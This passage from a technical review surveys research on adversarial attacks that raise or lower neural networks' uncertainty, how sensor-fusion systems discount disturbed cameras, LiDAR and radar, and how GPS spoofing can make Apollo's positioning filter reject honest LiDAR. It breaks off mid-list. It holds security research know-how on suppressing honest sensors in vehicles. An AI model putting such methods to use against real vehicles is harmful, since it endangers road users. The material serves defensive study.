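| Softmax, one ResNet50 network | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 | 0.582 |
| Ensemble of 5 ResNet50 networks | 0.064 | 0.155 | 0.523 | 0.559 |
| Ensemble of 10 ResNet50 networks | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 | 0.556 |
| Dropout entropy, MobileNetV2 | 0.095 | 0.343 | 0.623 | 0.638 |
| Dropout variance, MobileNetV2 | 0.120 | 0.371 | 0.624 | 0.641 |

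At ε = 0.005, the order of confidence was almost completely reversed for every estimate. Accuracy did not change for the softmax and ensemble models, and it changed by about a tenth of a percentage point for the dropout models, whose outputs vary randomly even without an attack. Larger ensembles were somewhat more robust, mainly against the weaker attack.

On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a disturbance with an ε of 0.0005 is 0.13 levels, and one with an ε of 0.005 is 1.3. Rounding to whole levels, as an ordinary image file does, would erase the smaller disturbance. It would also erase the larger one on some images, since the halving brought the average change for ResNet50 down to 0.57 levels. The results at 0.0005 are therefore weak evidence about a camera whose output has 8 bits per colour.

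This attack lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones, and only the first effect resembles suppression. The average error rate reflects both effects, and Galil and El-Yaniv do not report how much each contributes. They list the attacker's need to know the true labels as a weakness, but this matters less for suppression, because someone who wants an honest stream discounted only has to lower its confidence, whatever the label.

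In the black-box tests, Galil and El-Yaniv computed the disturbances on ten other ResNet50 networks and used the target only to check its label. With ε = 0.005, the average error rate rose from 0.070 to 0.437 for a ResNet50 target, but only from 0.069 to 0.185 for EfficientNetB0, which has a different design. An attacker who knows the type of network therefore has a large advantage even without its parameters.

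The SelectiveNet result is the closest to a hard cut-off in a fusion system, because the network itself rejects inputs it rates as unreliable. One version, trained on the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, had an error rate of 0.67% on the inputs it accepted. An attack on the output that decides whether to accept an input raised this to 7.72%. An attack on the softmax confidence raised it to 8.29%, even though it did not target the rejection mechanism.

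*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) defines an underconfidence attack more loosely, as any bounded disturbance that maximizes the uncertainty estimate, whether or not the label changes. The paper classes this attack as a threat to availability, because users or downstream software would start to disregard the model. But it tests only the opposite attack, which lowers uncertainty, and leaves underconfidence to future work.

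Ledda and colleagues attacked dropout, ensembles of five networks, and DUQ, a method that measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of the nearest class. With ε between 1/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the attacks lowered the uncertainty of all three. At 8/255, the variance fell to the order of 10⁻⁶ for ensembles and 10⁻⁴ for dropout networks. Ledda and colleagues conclude that ensembles are the least robust, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than single networks. The two studies used different measures and mostly different datasets, but the direction of the attack may also matter. If so, testing an estimator with attacks that lower uncertainty is a poor guide to how well it withstands attacks that raise uncertainty to suppress an honest sensor. Such tests are more relevant to attacks that make a false stream look certain.

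Ledda and colleagues tracked uncertainty during a label-changing attack and saw it rise, then fall. They attribute the rise to the prediction crossing from the correct class to a wrong one, and the fall to the wrong class becoming dominant. An underconfidence attack aims for the high-uncertainty region just before the label changes, but ordinary attacks often end well beyond it. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports three label-changing attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. At ε = 1/255, all three lowered both accuracy and entropy on most of 16 datasets, so the model was wrong more often and more certain, which is the reverse of what strict suppression needs.

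### Raising uncertainty and lowering it

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) compares attacks that raise and lower the uncertainty of the same model. The model is a small Bayesian neural network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Such a network has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed value for each, and it averages its predictions over many draws from that distribution. Before the attack, the entropy of its predictions was low for digits and higher for notMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J, so entropy could be used to filter out the letters.

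Arce and colleagues then raised the entropy of the digits and lowered that of the letters. They limited the size of each disturbance, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, to 0.5. That is about 0.018 per pixel if spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit. Raising the entropy of the digits was easier than lowering that of the letters, both when they pushed the average prediction towards equal probabilities and when they matched the whole predicted distribution to a target. At the limit of 0.5, attacking the digits alone made the network nearly useless for telling digits from letters.

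A plausible reason is that to raise entropy, the attacker only has to weaken the evidence for one digit, while to lower it, the attacker has to create evidence for a digit in a picture of a letter. If the same holds for sensors, making an honest stream look doubtful would be easier than making a false stream look convincing. But the network was very small by current standards, with two hidden layers of ten units each.

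The experiment is also not strict suppression, because its objective does not require the label to stay the same. A disturbance that pushes all ten probabilities towards 0.1 can easily make a wrong digit the most probable. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that its own attacks on MNIST classifiers made the undefended model spread its probability over more digits and often give a wrong answer too.

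### When the input cannot change gradually

Keeping the label the same is harder if the attacker cannot make arbitrarily small changes. Dang and colleagues studied graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as bank accounts linked by transactions. The attacker can only add or remove whole connections, and in these experiments could only change connections to the target node. A single change may be enough to alter the label.

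In one of their examples, a fraudster connects an account to both fraudulent and legitimate users, so that a fraud detection model still labels it as fraudulent but with 60% confidence instead of 99%. An automatic system might then ignore the warning even though the label is correct, much like that of a suppressed camera.

Dang and colleagues found that the gap objective here does not target the lowest possible confidence, and that it pulls the top two classes together with constant strength, so it tends to overshoot when they are already close. Their own attack therefore maximizes entropy, avoids connections that are likely to change the label, and tries to restore the label if it does change. It also keeps several partly altered graphs as candidates instead of just one.

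This attack succeeded on all 100 targets in one white-box test and lowered confidence by 0.36. A simpler gradient attack with the gap objective succeeded on 76 and lowered confidence by 0.29. Flipping the target's graph connections at random, which requires no knowledge of the model, also succeeded on all 100 and lowered confidence by 0.24, about two thirds of the largest drop.

The effect was smaller when measured by expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For one calibrated model on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, the error was 0.045 without an attack, 0.048 under the gap attack and 0.089 under the full attack. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than this error, so if accuracy stayed the same, the full attack lowered average confidence on Cora by at most about 0.13 (0.045 + 0.089), far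 less than the 0.36 in the test with 100 targets.

Dang and colleagues also calculate the effect of a perfect underconfidence attack. It would lower the confidence in every answer to 1/n, where n is the number of classes, so the calibration error would equal the accuracy minus 1/n. For a model with 80% accuracy and seven classes, that is 0.66. The error would be larger for a more accurate model. The measured values show how far the label constraint and the limited number of changes kept the attack from that ideal.

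*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that, without altering any inputs, a model's owner can train it to be uncertain about a chosen region of them while still labeling them correctly. Checking the model's accuracy would therefore not reveal the problem. In a fusion system, the supplier of one sensor's network could in principle use such training to make the system discount that sensor on chosen inputs.

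### Making a familiar input look out of distribution

The simplest OOD detector based on the same softmax probabilities treats an input as unfamiliar if its highest probability falls below a threshold. An attacker can get a familiar image rejected by making the probabilities more equal, as in an entropy attack. A Mahalanobis detector measures how far the image's features are from the training data, so the attacker uses the gradient of that distance to change the pixels and increase it.

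Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, carried out both attacks with full access to the models, using ten steps and an ε of only 1/255. In their example of the danger, a small disturbance makes the detector reject a stop sign as unfamiliar, and the car does not take the correct action.

Chen and colleagues mainly measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher out-of-distribution (OOD) score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing gives 50%. On German traffic signs, the attack reduced the AUROC of the softmax detector from 98.5% to 73.3% and that of the Mahalanobis detector from 98.3% to 70.5%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the softmax detector fell from 91.6% to 10.3% and the Mahalanobis detector from 88.5% to 32.5%. But the attack made familiar images look unfamiliar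 and unfamiliar images look familiar at the same time, so these numbers do not separately measure the first effect, which is the one that matters for suppression.

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) tested each direction separately. The paper proposes a more robust training method, but the results below come from an undefended detector used for comparison. Its network was trained to give all classes nearly equal probabilities on unrelated images, but not to resist attacks. The attacks used 40 steps and an ε of 8/255. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

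| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | No attack | Familiar attacked | Unfamiliar attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 100.0 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 99.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 96.6 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places | 93.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | 99.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs | Textures | 98.8 | 4.8 | 15.0 |

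The detector almost always scored the attacked in-distribution images as more out of distribution than the images that really were out of distribution. Results were similar with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, where the AUROC fell below 3% in all five comparisons.

A fusion system would normally reject inputs using a threshold that its designer set in advance. An AUROC does not directly give the share of inputs that such a threshold rejects, but it does constrain that share. With an AUROC of 4.8%, any threshold strict enough to reject half of the textures must also reject at least 90% of the attacked traffic signs.

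The table does not confirm Arce and colleagues' finding that raising uncertainty is easier than lowering it. In five of the seven comparisons, attacking the unfamiliar images did slightly more damage. At 8/255 both attacks succeed almost completely, so any difference in difficulty would be hard to see.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Lyons Keenan and colleagues required the classifier's label to stay the same. This hardly mattered for their purposes, because a system that rejects an image never uses its label. A test of strict suppression would need the label check that Galil and El-Yaniv used. The check would probably weaken the attack on a softmax score somewhat, but it would not rule it out, because the class probabilities can be almost equal with the correct class still slightly ahead.

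### Uncertainty scores that do not move together

If a fusion rule uses a score other than softmax confidence, lowering that confidence may not affect the score. Suppose an attack moves all the networks in an ensemble from the same confident answer to the same near tie. The total entropy rises, but the epistemic part stays at zero because the networks still agree. A rule that discounts a stream only for epistemic uncertainty would not change the stream's weight.

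Feature distance can also stay almost the same while confidence falls. Suppose a network describes each image by 512 features, and each class forms a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The squared distance of a normal image from its class centre is then 512 on average, with a standard deviation of 32. Let the centres of "pedestrian" and "cyclist" be 6 units apart. Moving a typical pedestrian image almost 3 units towards the cyclist centre, to just short of the halfway point, reduces the confidence from almost 1 to just over 0.5. This adds only about 9 to the squared distance, which is well within the normal variation.

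Conversely, an attacker could get a stream rejected as unfamiliar without reducing its confidence. In the same example, moving the features in a direction unrelated to either class leaves the probabilities unchanged. A shift of about 7 units would take an average image past a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. Whether a small change to the pixels can produce such a shift depends on the network.

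Arce and colleagues had a similar problem with a linear regression model. Its predictive variance has a constant part for noise, which changing the input cannot affect, and an epistemic part that grows with distance from the training data. With 1,000 data points, the epistemic part is so small that they considered an attack unlikely to work. They cut the data to ten points and tried to quadruple the variance at a point inside the training data, but even a disturbance of one standard deviation of the input data was not enough.

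Chen and colleagues altered images by up to 1/255 to change the classifier's label, then ran the OOD detectors on them. At a threshold that rejects 5% of normal familiar images, the Mahalanobis detector rejected 7.1% of the altered images for CIFAR-10 and 4.3% for CIFAR-100. The attack hardly showed in the feature distance, even though it was meant to change the softmax output. But because it was a label-changing attack, the result does not prove that an underconfidence attack would affect the distance as little.

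In other experiments the scores did move together. Galil and El-Yaniv measured epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the probabilities across dropout runs. For MobileNetV2 at ε = 0.005, attacking the variance directly raised the average error rate from 0.120 to 0.453, but attacking the ordinary softmax confidence raised it to 0.624.

The softmax may explain part of this effect. With two classes, a small variation in the raw scores changes a probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.056 at p = 0.94 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. The same variation in raw scores therefore produces about twenty times as much variance in the probabilities at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.94. A measure meant to capture epistemic uncertainty can rise just because the input has moved closer to the boundary between two classes.

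Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that an attack aimed at entropy also damaged a detector based on relative Mahalanobis distance, although they note that it is not the best attack on such a score. On their robustly trained network, attacking the familiar images lowered this detector's average AUROC from 83.2% to 69.7%, and the entropy-based detector's by nearly the same amount, from 91.1% to 78.2%. An attacker who does not know which score a fusion rule uses therefore has some reason to start with softmax confidence, but cannot be sure that the attack will also affect the other scores.

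## Do fusion systems really discount a disturbed sensor?

Some fusion systems do, but only when the disturbance changes the score that sets the sensor's weight. Some disturbances that ruin a camera image barely change common uncertainty scores, and an attack designed to cause wrong answers can even make the disturbed sensor look more certain.

The experiments below test whether fusion systems discount a disturbed sensor, but they don't test suppression itself. None perturbed a clean stream to lower its weight while checking that its own label stayed the same. They used fog, blur, noise, glare or label-changing attacks, and most reported only the accuracy of the fused output.

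### Which disturbances lower the weight

In *UNO*, Tian, Cheung and colleagues (2019) come closest to reporting fusion weights. Their system classifies every pixel of a scene using a colour camera and a depth sensor. They trained it in a driving simulator on clear scenes and moderate fog, then tested it on denser fog and on disturbances absent from the training data.

The system averages an uncertainty measure over the whole image and compares the result with the training data. This gives the *deviation ratio*

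δ = μ / (μ + max(0, m − μ − σ))

where m is the average for the current image, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in training. The ratio is 1 for an ordinary image and shrinks once m exceeds μ by more than one standard deviation. The system multiplies the stream's raw class scores by δ before the softmax. This flattens the probabilities but keeps their order, so every pixel keeps its label.

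A rule called noisy-or then combines the two streams. If they give a class the probabilities p and q, its fused score is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The system then rescales the scores so that they add up to one across all classes. A confident stream therefore dominates one whose probabilities have been flattened.

Tian and colleagues tried three standard measures of uncertainty: the entropy of a single prediction, the entropy of the average over several dropout runs, and mutual information, which is the epistemic part of that entropy. In a foggy example, all three were high along the edges of objects but missed the distant area obscured by fog. To correct this, they trained a small network called TempNet, which outputs a scaling factor for each pixel. Its training rewards factors that give the correct class a high probability, so it learns to output low factors where the main network tends to fail.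 In the same example, TempNet marked the foggy area.

The table gives the average deviation ratio of the disturbed stream for each measure. The undisturbed stream's ratio stayed at 1.00 throughout.

| Disturbance | Entropy, single run | Entropy, dropout | Mutual information | TempNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: dense fog | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| Camera: motion blur | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
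| Camera: brightness | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Camera: blackout | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Camera: impulse noise | 0.26 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Depth: Gaussian noise | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Depth: shot noise | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Depth: impulse noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

No measure reacts to every disturbance. Mutual information reduces a blurred camera's weight to almost nothing but hardly reacts to a blacked-out camera, and TempNet does the opposite. Fog also affects the standard measures, with mutual information falling to 0.42. TempNet shows where the fog is, but the fusion rule uses only the average of its map, which barely changes, so the correction does little to reduce the camera's weight in fog.

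The finished system computes one ratio from TempNet and one from the single-run entropy, and uses the smaller. This covers more kinds of fault but also makes suppression easier, because an attacker needs to lower only one of the two ratios.

Lou and colleagues found that, in dense fog, the camera in their camera-LiDAR system became much more uncertain about the position of falsely detected objects, while the LiDAR became slightly less uncertain. A fusion rule that compared the raw uncertainty values would therefore shift weight to the LiDAR, even though fog had degraded its data too.

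### What discounting gains

When a measure reacted to a disturbance, discounting the sensor usually helped. Tian and colleagues scored their system by the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect. With motion blur on the camera, plain noisy-or fusion scored 72.8. Adding the TempNet ratio, which did not react to the blur, raised the score to 73.4, and adding the entropy ratio instead raised it to 81.2. With the camera blacked out, mutual information gave 73.4 and entropy 79.7.

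The contrast is sharper with SSMA, a fusion network that learns how to combine the streams. SSMA scored 87.4 in clear conditions but only 33.0 with the camera blacked out, while the finished UNO system scored 82.6 and 79.7. In dense fog, however, SSMA scored 82.6 and UNO scored 77.7. The camera evidently still provided useful information in fog, so UNO had little to gain from discounting it.

Lou and colleagues added their learned gate, UMoE, to two existing systems that used the same camera detector but different LiDAR detectors (SECOND and PointPillars).

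The camera attack tried to change the labels of objects by altering each pixel by at most 4/255, and the blinding test overlaid a bright spot on the image. The table gives average precision in percent for cars of moderate difficulty. The two clear baselines differ because the first three rows use one driving dataset and the last three use another.

| Condition | SECOND, no gate | SECOND, UMoE | PointPillars, no gate | PointPillars, UMoE |
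|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 81.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| Camera attack | 77.7 | 77.8 | 75.4 | 77.8 |
| Camera blinding | 78.3 | 81.8 | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| Clear, second dataset | 48.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 45.5 |
| Dense fog | 31.9 | 35.5 | 27.8 | 37.2 |
| Snow | 41.1 | 44.3 | 40.2 | 40.3 |

The largest improvements that Lou and colleagues report, all for the PointPillars version on easy objects, are 10.67 points in extreme weather, 3.17 under the camera attack and 5.40 under blinding. The table also shows almost no gain for SECOND under attack or for PointPillars in snow. But the models for the weather tests had trained only on clear scenes, so the gate did not learn its reaction to fog from foggy examples.

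Lou and colleagues suggest that the gate lowers the confidence of false detections that have high uncertainty. They did not report the confidence changes, so the accuracy figures support this explanation only indirectly. Uncertainty scores alone were not enough. When they removed the gate and the small network for each sensor and fed the scores straight into the fusion network, the SECOND version scored 75.6 under the camera attack, compared with 77.7 for the system without uncertainty scores.

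One of the gate's inputs is a ratio that falls when a detection is less confident or more uncertain than correct detections usually are. An underconfidence attack on the detection of a real pedestrian would lower this ratio. The gate has learned to treat detections with a low ratio as probably false, so it might well discount this one, but nobody has tested this on UMoE.

### When confidence weights make no difference

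Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, compared three ways of fusing two streams when one of them fails. They used three tasks with two classes each:

- predicting whether a Reddit post about climate will get high engagement, from its text and from data about its author and community
- telling whether readers' reactions to a Kyiv news channel show mainly distress or support, from the text and from behavioural data
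- judging whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative, from the words and from sound and video

A simple classifier handled each stream. To simulate a failure, the researchers rescaled and shifted one stream's data and added noise. The first fusion method averages the two classifiers' probabilities. The second weights each stream by its confidence, max(p, 1 − p). The third also lowers a stream's weight when its recent data have drifted from reference data, which it measures by how well a separate classifier can tell the two apart. The table gives the error rates for each method and for the better single stream.

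| Task and failed stream | Averaging | Confidence weights | Drift-based weights | Best single stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, none | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.254 | 0.234 |
| Reddit, text | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Reddit, author data | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.240 | 0.234 |
| Kyiv, none | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.227 | 0.221 |
| Kyiv, text | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.482 | 0.345 |
| Kyiv, behaviour | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.230 | 0.221 |
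| Speech, none | 0.331 | 0.331 | 0.333 | 0.334 |
| Speech, words | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| Speech, sound and video | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.322 | 0.334 |

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that confidence weighting fails because a degraded stream becomes confidently wrong. But the exact tie between the first two columns does not show this, because it follows from the algebra. Suppose the streams give one of the two classes the probabilities ½ + a and ½ + b. Averaging chooses that class when a + b > 0. Confidence weighting chooses it when

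a(½ + |a|) + b(½ + |b|) > 0

The function x(½ + |x|) always increases with x, and reversing the sign of x reverses only the function's sign, so this condition is also equivalent to a + b > 0. With two streams, two classes and these weights, confidence weighting therefore never changes the decision, regardless of the failed stream's confidence.

The error rates give some support to the explanation. When the Reddit text failed, averaging was wrong on 45.0% of posts and the intact stream on 29.4%, so on at least 15.6% of all posts, averaging was wrong and the intact stream was right. On those posts, the failed stream must have been wrong and more confident than the intact one. The table does not show whether the failed stream's confidence had dropped from its normal level.

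An attacker could not exploit the confidence weights in this design because they have no effect on the decision. An underconfidence attack could still work by moving *a* towards zero, so that the other stream determines the decision. This result does not extend to fusion rules with stronger weights or more classes, where a drop in confidence can change the decision through the weights.

The drift-based weights did discount the failed stream in several cases, and on the speech task, fusion with these weights did as well as the intact stream alone. When no stream had failed, however, the weights raised the error rate on Reddit from 0.227 to 0.254, although Shakhovska and colleagues say the protection does no harm in clean conditions.

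The rule also gave no benefit when the Kyiv text failed, although the behavioural data alone would have lowered the error from 0.480 to 0.345. Shakhovska and colleagues describe the behavioural data as weak and drifting. If the drift lowered that stream's weight too, the rule discounted the only stream that could have helped, with no attacker involved.

### Cameras and radars

The camera-radar experiments by Zhou and colleagues show how unequally a fusion system can treat its sensors. They disturbed the camera with three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur and a distorting lens. They disturbed the radar by introducing distance errors of up to 200%, deleting up to 70% of the radar points and adding up to 50% false points.

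The table gives the worst result for each of the five models. Higher is better for the two object detectors, RADIANT and CRN, and lower is better for the other three, which estimate distance. Some of the normal values differ between the camera and radar tests, so only the change within each test is meaningful. For RC-PDA, which has two sets of camera results, the table uses the one with the lower normal error.

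| Model | Measure | Camera disturbed: normal → worst | Radar disturbed: normal → worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection score | 0.363 → 0.270 | 0.380 → 0.365 |
| CRN | Detection score | 0.473 → 0.353 | 0.575 → 0.530 |
| RC-PDA | Average error | 0.831 → 2.851 | 0.884 → 1.069 |
| Cam&mmWave | Average error | 2.037 → 10.786 | 2.037 → 2.307 |
| DORN | Average error | 2.384 → 10.799 | 2.258 → 2.637 |

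Disturbing the camera lowered the detectors' scores by about a quarter and multiplied the distance errors by between 3.4 and 5.3. Disturbing the radar lowered the scores by 4% and 8% and raised the distance errors by 13% to 21%. The disturbances have no common scale of strength, so part of the gap may reflect the choice of tests.

Besides the models' dependence on camera detections, Zhou and colleagues cite how the models filter radar data. Many designs give each radar point a learned confidence weight, so a low-confidence point contributes little, and some can fall back almost entirely on the camera. The models have no comparable protection against a bad image.

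These results could mean that the systems discount a disturbed radar, or that the radar already has little influence. The second explanation fits several of the numbers. Deleting 70% of the points lowered CRN's score only from 0.575 to 0.559, and adding 10% false points slightly raised the scores of both detectors. Suppressing an honest radar in such a system would probably be easy but have little effect, at least on detection.

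As a control for the camera, researchers could replace the blurred image with a blank one and measure the error again. If the blurred image causes a larger error than the blank one, the system is still using the blurred image. If the errors are about equal, either the system has discounted the image or the blur has removed everything useful from it, and researchers would need a record of the weights to tell which.

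In their survey of attacks on vehicles, Zhang, Luo and colleagues use diagrams to show how errors spread. In these diagrams, a sensor attack gets past fusion only if its error dominates the fused result. They judge by hand whether it does, and add notes such as "camera dominates sensor fusion". Zhou and colleagues' measurements support that note for five research models, but not for commercial vehicles.

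### Attacks that make a bad stream look better

Deliberate attacks can have the reverse effect on uncertainty. In *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) attacked one randomly chosen stream of each input to try to cause wrong answers. The attack took ten steps and was limited to 8/255. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three evidential methods on PIE, a collection of face images, and on photographs of scenes.

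| Method | PIE, no attack | PIE, attacked | Scenes, no attack | Scenes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Multi-View Classification | 91.9 | 17.8 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Its later extension | 93.8 | 40.3 | 71.6 | 13.5 |
| Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning | 93.7 | 41.6 | 73.2 | 6.7 |

One attacked stream ruined most of the decisions. If fusion had discounted that stream, accuracy should have stayed close to what the remaining streams can achieve. Wang and colleagues also found that the third method's uncertainty on PIE was significantly lower under attack than on clean data. Their own method, which trains on attacked examples, kept an accuracy of 89.0% on PIE.

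The attack succeeds by creating strong evidence for a wrong class, and in an evidential network more evidence means less uncertainty. Suppose a LiDAR has belief 0.6 in a pedestrian, 0.1 in a clear road and uncertainty 0.3. A corrupted camera has belief 0.05 in a pedestrian, 0.85 in a clear road and uncertainty 0.1. To combine them with Dempster's rule, add each sensor's uncertainty to its belief in a class, multiply the two sums, and pick the class with the larger product. The products are (0.6 + 0.3)(0.05 + 0.1) = 0.14 for the pedestrian and (0.1 + 0.3)(0.85 + 0.1) = 0.38 for the clear road, so the fused answer is "clear road". If the camera's uncertainty had risen to 0.7 and its beliefs had shrunk in proportion, the products would be 0.65 and 0.39, and the fused answer would be "pedestrian".

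In Lou and colleagues' system, by contrast, uncertainty generally rose when an attack disturbed the camera, especially for false detections. The tasks and uncertainty measures differ, but attack strength may also matter. In the single-model experiments, uncertainty rose and then fell during a label-changing attack, so a weak attack may stop while uncertainty is still high.

A fusion rule that fails to discount a corrupted stream may still be open to suppression. Wang and colleagues showed that small disturbances can raise the evidence a long way, but suppression requires lowering it, and they did not show that this is equally easy.

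### Changing the weights but not the content

Of these studies, a robustness test by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to suppression. At test time, they multiplied each stream's features by a random factor between 0.05 and 0.99 to imitate differences in scale between the streams. A factor near 0.05 makes a stream weak relative to the others but leaves the pattern in its data unchanged.

The effect varied greatly by method and dataset. On LandUse, a collection of aerial photographs, Trusted Multi-View Classification averaged 61.0% accuracy on undisturbed data. When the data was disturbed, its accuracy fell to 52.8% in one random draw and 56.9% in another. On the Caltech-6V dataset, its accuracy stayed at about 94%. The accuracy of FUML, a more recent evidential method, fell from 76.6% to 45.4% and 42.1% on LandUse.

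Zhang and colleagues' router was the most accurate method in nine of the ten tests. However, rescaling reduced its accuracy on LandUse from 80.5% to 64.0% and 65.2%, a larger drop than that of Trusted Multi-View Classification. Replacing uncertainty weights with a learned router therefore does not by itself prevent rescaling from reducing accuracy.

This test differs from suppression because the factors were random and applied to all the streams at once. Zhang and colleagues also reported only the final accuracy, so some of the loss may come from branches that misclassified the shrunken features rather than from a problem with the weights.

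UNO's deviation ratio is an average over the whole image, so a disturbance in one part can reduce the influence of another. This may give an attacker another way to change a weight without touching the relevant content. Suppose the average entropy in training was 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If an attacker raises the entropy to 1.0 in the third of the image that shows the sky, and the rest stays at 0.2, the image average rises to 0.47 and the deviation ratio falls to 0.48.

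At a pixel on a pedestrian, far from the sky, the camera's raw scores for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "clear road" might be 4, 1 and 0. Multiplying them by 0.48 would lower the probability of "pedestrian" from 0.94 to 0.72. If the depth sensor wrongly gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.10 and "clear road" a probability of 0.85, noisy-or fusion scores the classes as follows before rescaling.

| | Pedestrian | Clear road |
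|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| After the attack | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The fused label changes to "clear road" even though the camera's label for that pixel stays "pedestrian". In theory this is strict suppression, but it assumes that the attacker can raise the entropy of the sky without affecting the pedestrian, and nobody has tried this attack on UNO. Tian and colleagues had good reason to average over the image, because earlier work had found uncertainty measures unreliable for single pixels.

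### Sensitive and insensitive rules

A fusion rule that hardly reacts to disturbances gives an attacker little to exploit, but it keeps using bad data, which can severely degrade its results, as SSMA's collapse with a blacked-out camera shows. A rule that reacts strongly limits the damage from a broken sensor, but an attacker who can trigger the reaction can make the system discount a working one. For instance, with mutual information as its measure, UNO would cut a blurred camera's raw scores to about an eighth, whether or not the camera's labels were still correct.

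Better tuning cannot fully remove this conflict. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit for any rule that sees only what each stream reports about itself, such as its uncertainty. Let s be those reports and w* the ideal weights for an input. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least μ as the weights move away from the ideal, the average extra loss is at least

(μ/2) · E[Var(w* | s)]

The variance is above zero whenever inputs with the same reports need different weights. A suppressed camera that is still right and a fogged camera that is wrong may report the same uncertainty. If the ideal camera weight is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, and the two are equally common, such a rule does best by giving the camera a weight of 0.5 every time. To do better, it needs information from outside the stream, such as what the other sensors detect or what the camera showed a moment earlier.

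## What happens to vehicle positioning when the honest source loses weight?

The estimated position can drift far enough to send the car off the road if another source is supplying false positions. In tests of Baidu's positioning software, false GPS positions pulled the estimate slightly off course. The software then rejected the correct LiDAR positions, which the attack had not altered, because they no longer matched the estimate.

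A positioning filter checks each measurement against recent data and the other sensors. This usually keeps bad measurements from corrupting the position estimate, but once the estimate is wrong, the check can exclude the honest sensor.

### GPS, LiDAR and inertial data

A self-driving car has to know its position to within centimetres, because it relies on a stored map for lane shapes and traffic lights. Most designs combine three sources:

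- GPS gives a position anywhere with a view of the sky. Good receivers are accurate to centimetres with corrections from ground stations, but atmospheric delays and reflected signals can degrade them.
- A LiDAR locator matches the current laser scan to a three-dimensional map and outputs a position with a stated uncertainty. Rain, fog and outdated maps make the match worse.
- An inertial measurement unit senses acceleration and rotation. It needs no outside signal, but its errors accumulate.

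Shen and colleagues studied the fusion software in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. The software's position estimates are normally accurate to about 5 centimetres. Its Kalman filter predicts the vehicle's position from inertial readings 200 times a second, and corrects the prediction with a LiDAR position five times a second and a GPS position once a second.

A GPS spoofer transmits false satellite signals that are stronger than the real ones, so the receiver computes a position the attacker chose. The fusion filter rejects positions that are too far from its own estimate, and a false position that it accepts moves the estimate only part of the way toward it. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the first false position shifted the estimate by at most 6 centimetres.

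Five LiDAR corrections then arrive before the next GPS position. If the LiDAR is correct and has gain K, each correction removes a fraction K of the error, so after n corrections the remaining fraction is

(1 − K)ⁿ

The table shows how much of a GPS-induced error remains for two values of K, treating the gain as constant and ignoring velocity.

| LiDAR updates per GPS update | Error left, K = 0.5 | Error left, K = 0.1 |
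|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 5 | 3% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |

Apollo processes five LiDAR updates for every false position. If LiDAR has a high weight, those updates correct almost all of the error before the next false position arrives, but if its weight is low, more than half of the error remains and the attacker can add to it.

Shen and colleagues tested how far spoofing could move the position estimate of Apollo's filter within ten GPS updates, or ten seconds. At each update, they tried offsets of up to 10 metres to either side and kept the one that moved the estimate furthest. On synthetic data without noise, the estimate never moved more than 7.6 centimetres. On a real recording, the error stayed below the 0.895 metres needed to leave a local road in 76% of the ten-second windows, but exceeded 2 metres in 14%.

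### The take-over effect

In all the windows with errors above 2 metres, the error grew exponentially. Shen and colleagues call the cause the *take-over effect*, in which the spoofed source dominates the estimate and the filter rejects the honest source as an outlier. It develops in four steps:

1. For a while, the LiDAR locator reports high uncertainty, or the filter is unsure of its own estimate.
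2. The filter moves further towards the false GPS position, and if the LiDAR's uncertainty is high, the LiDAR corrects less of the error.
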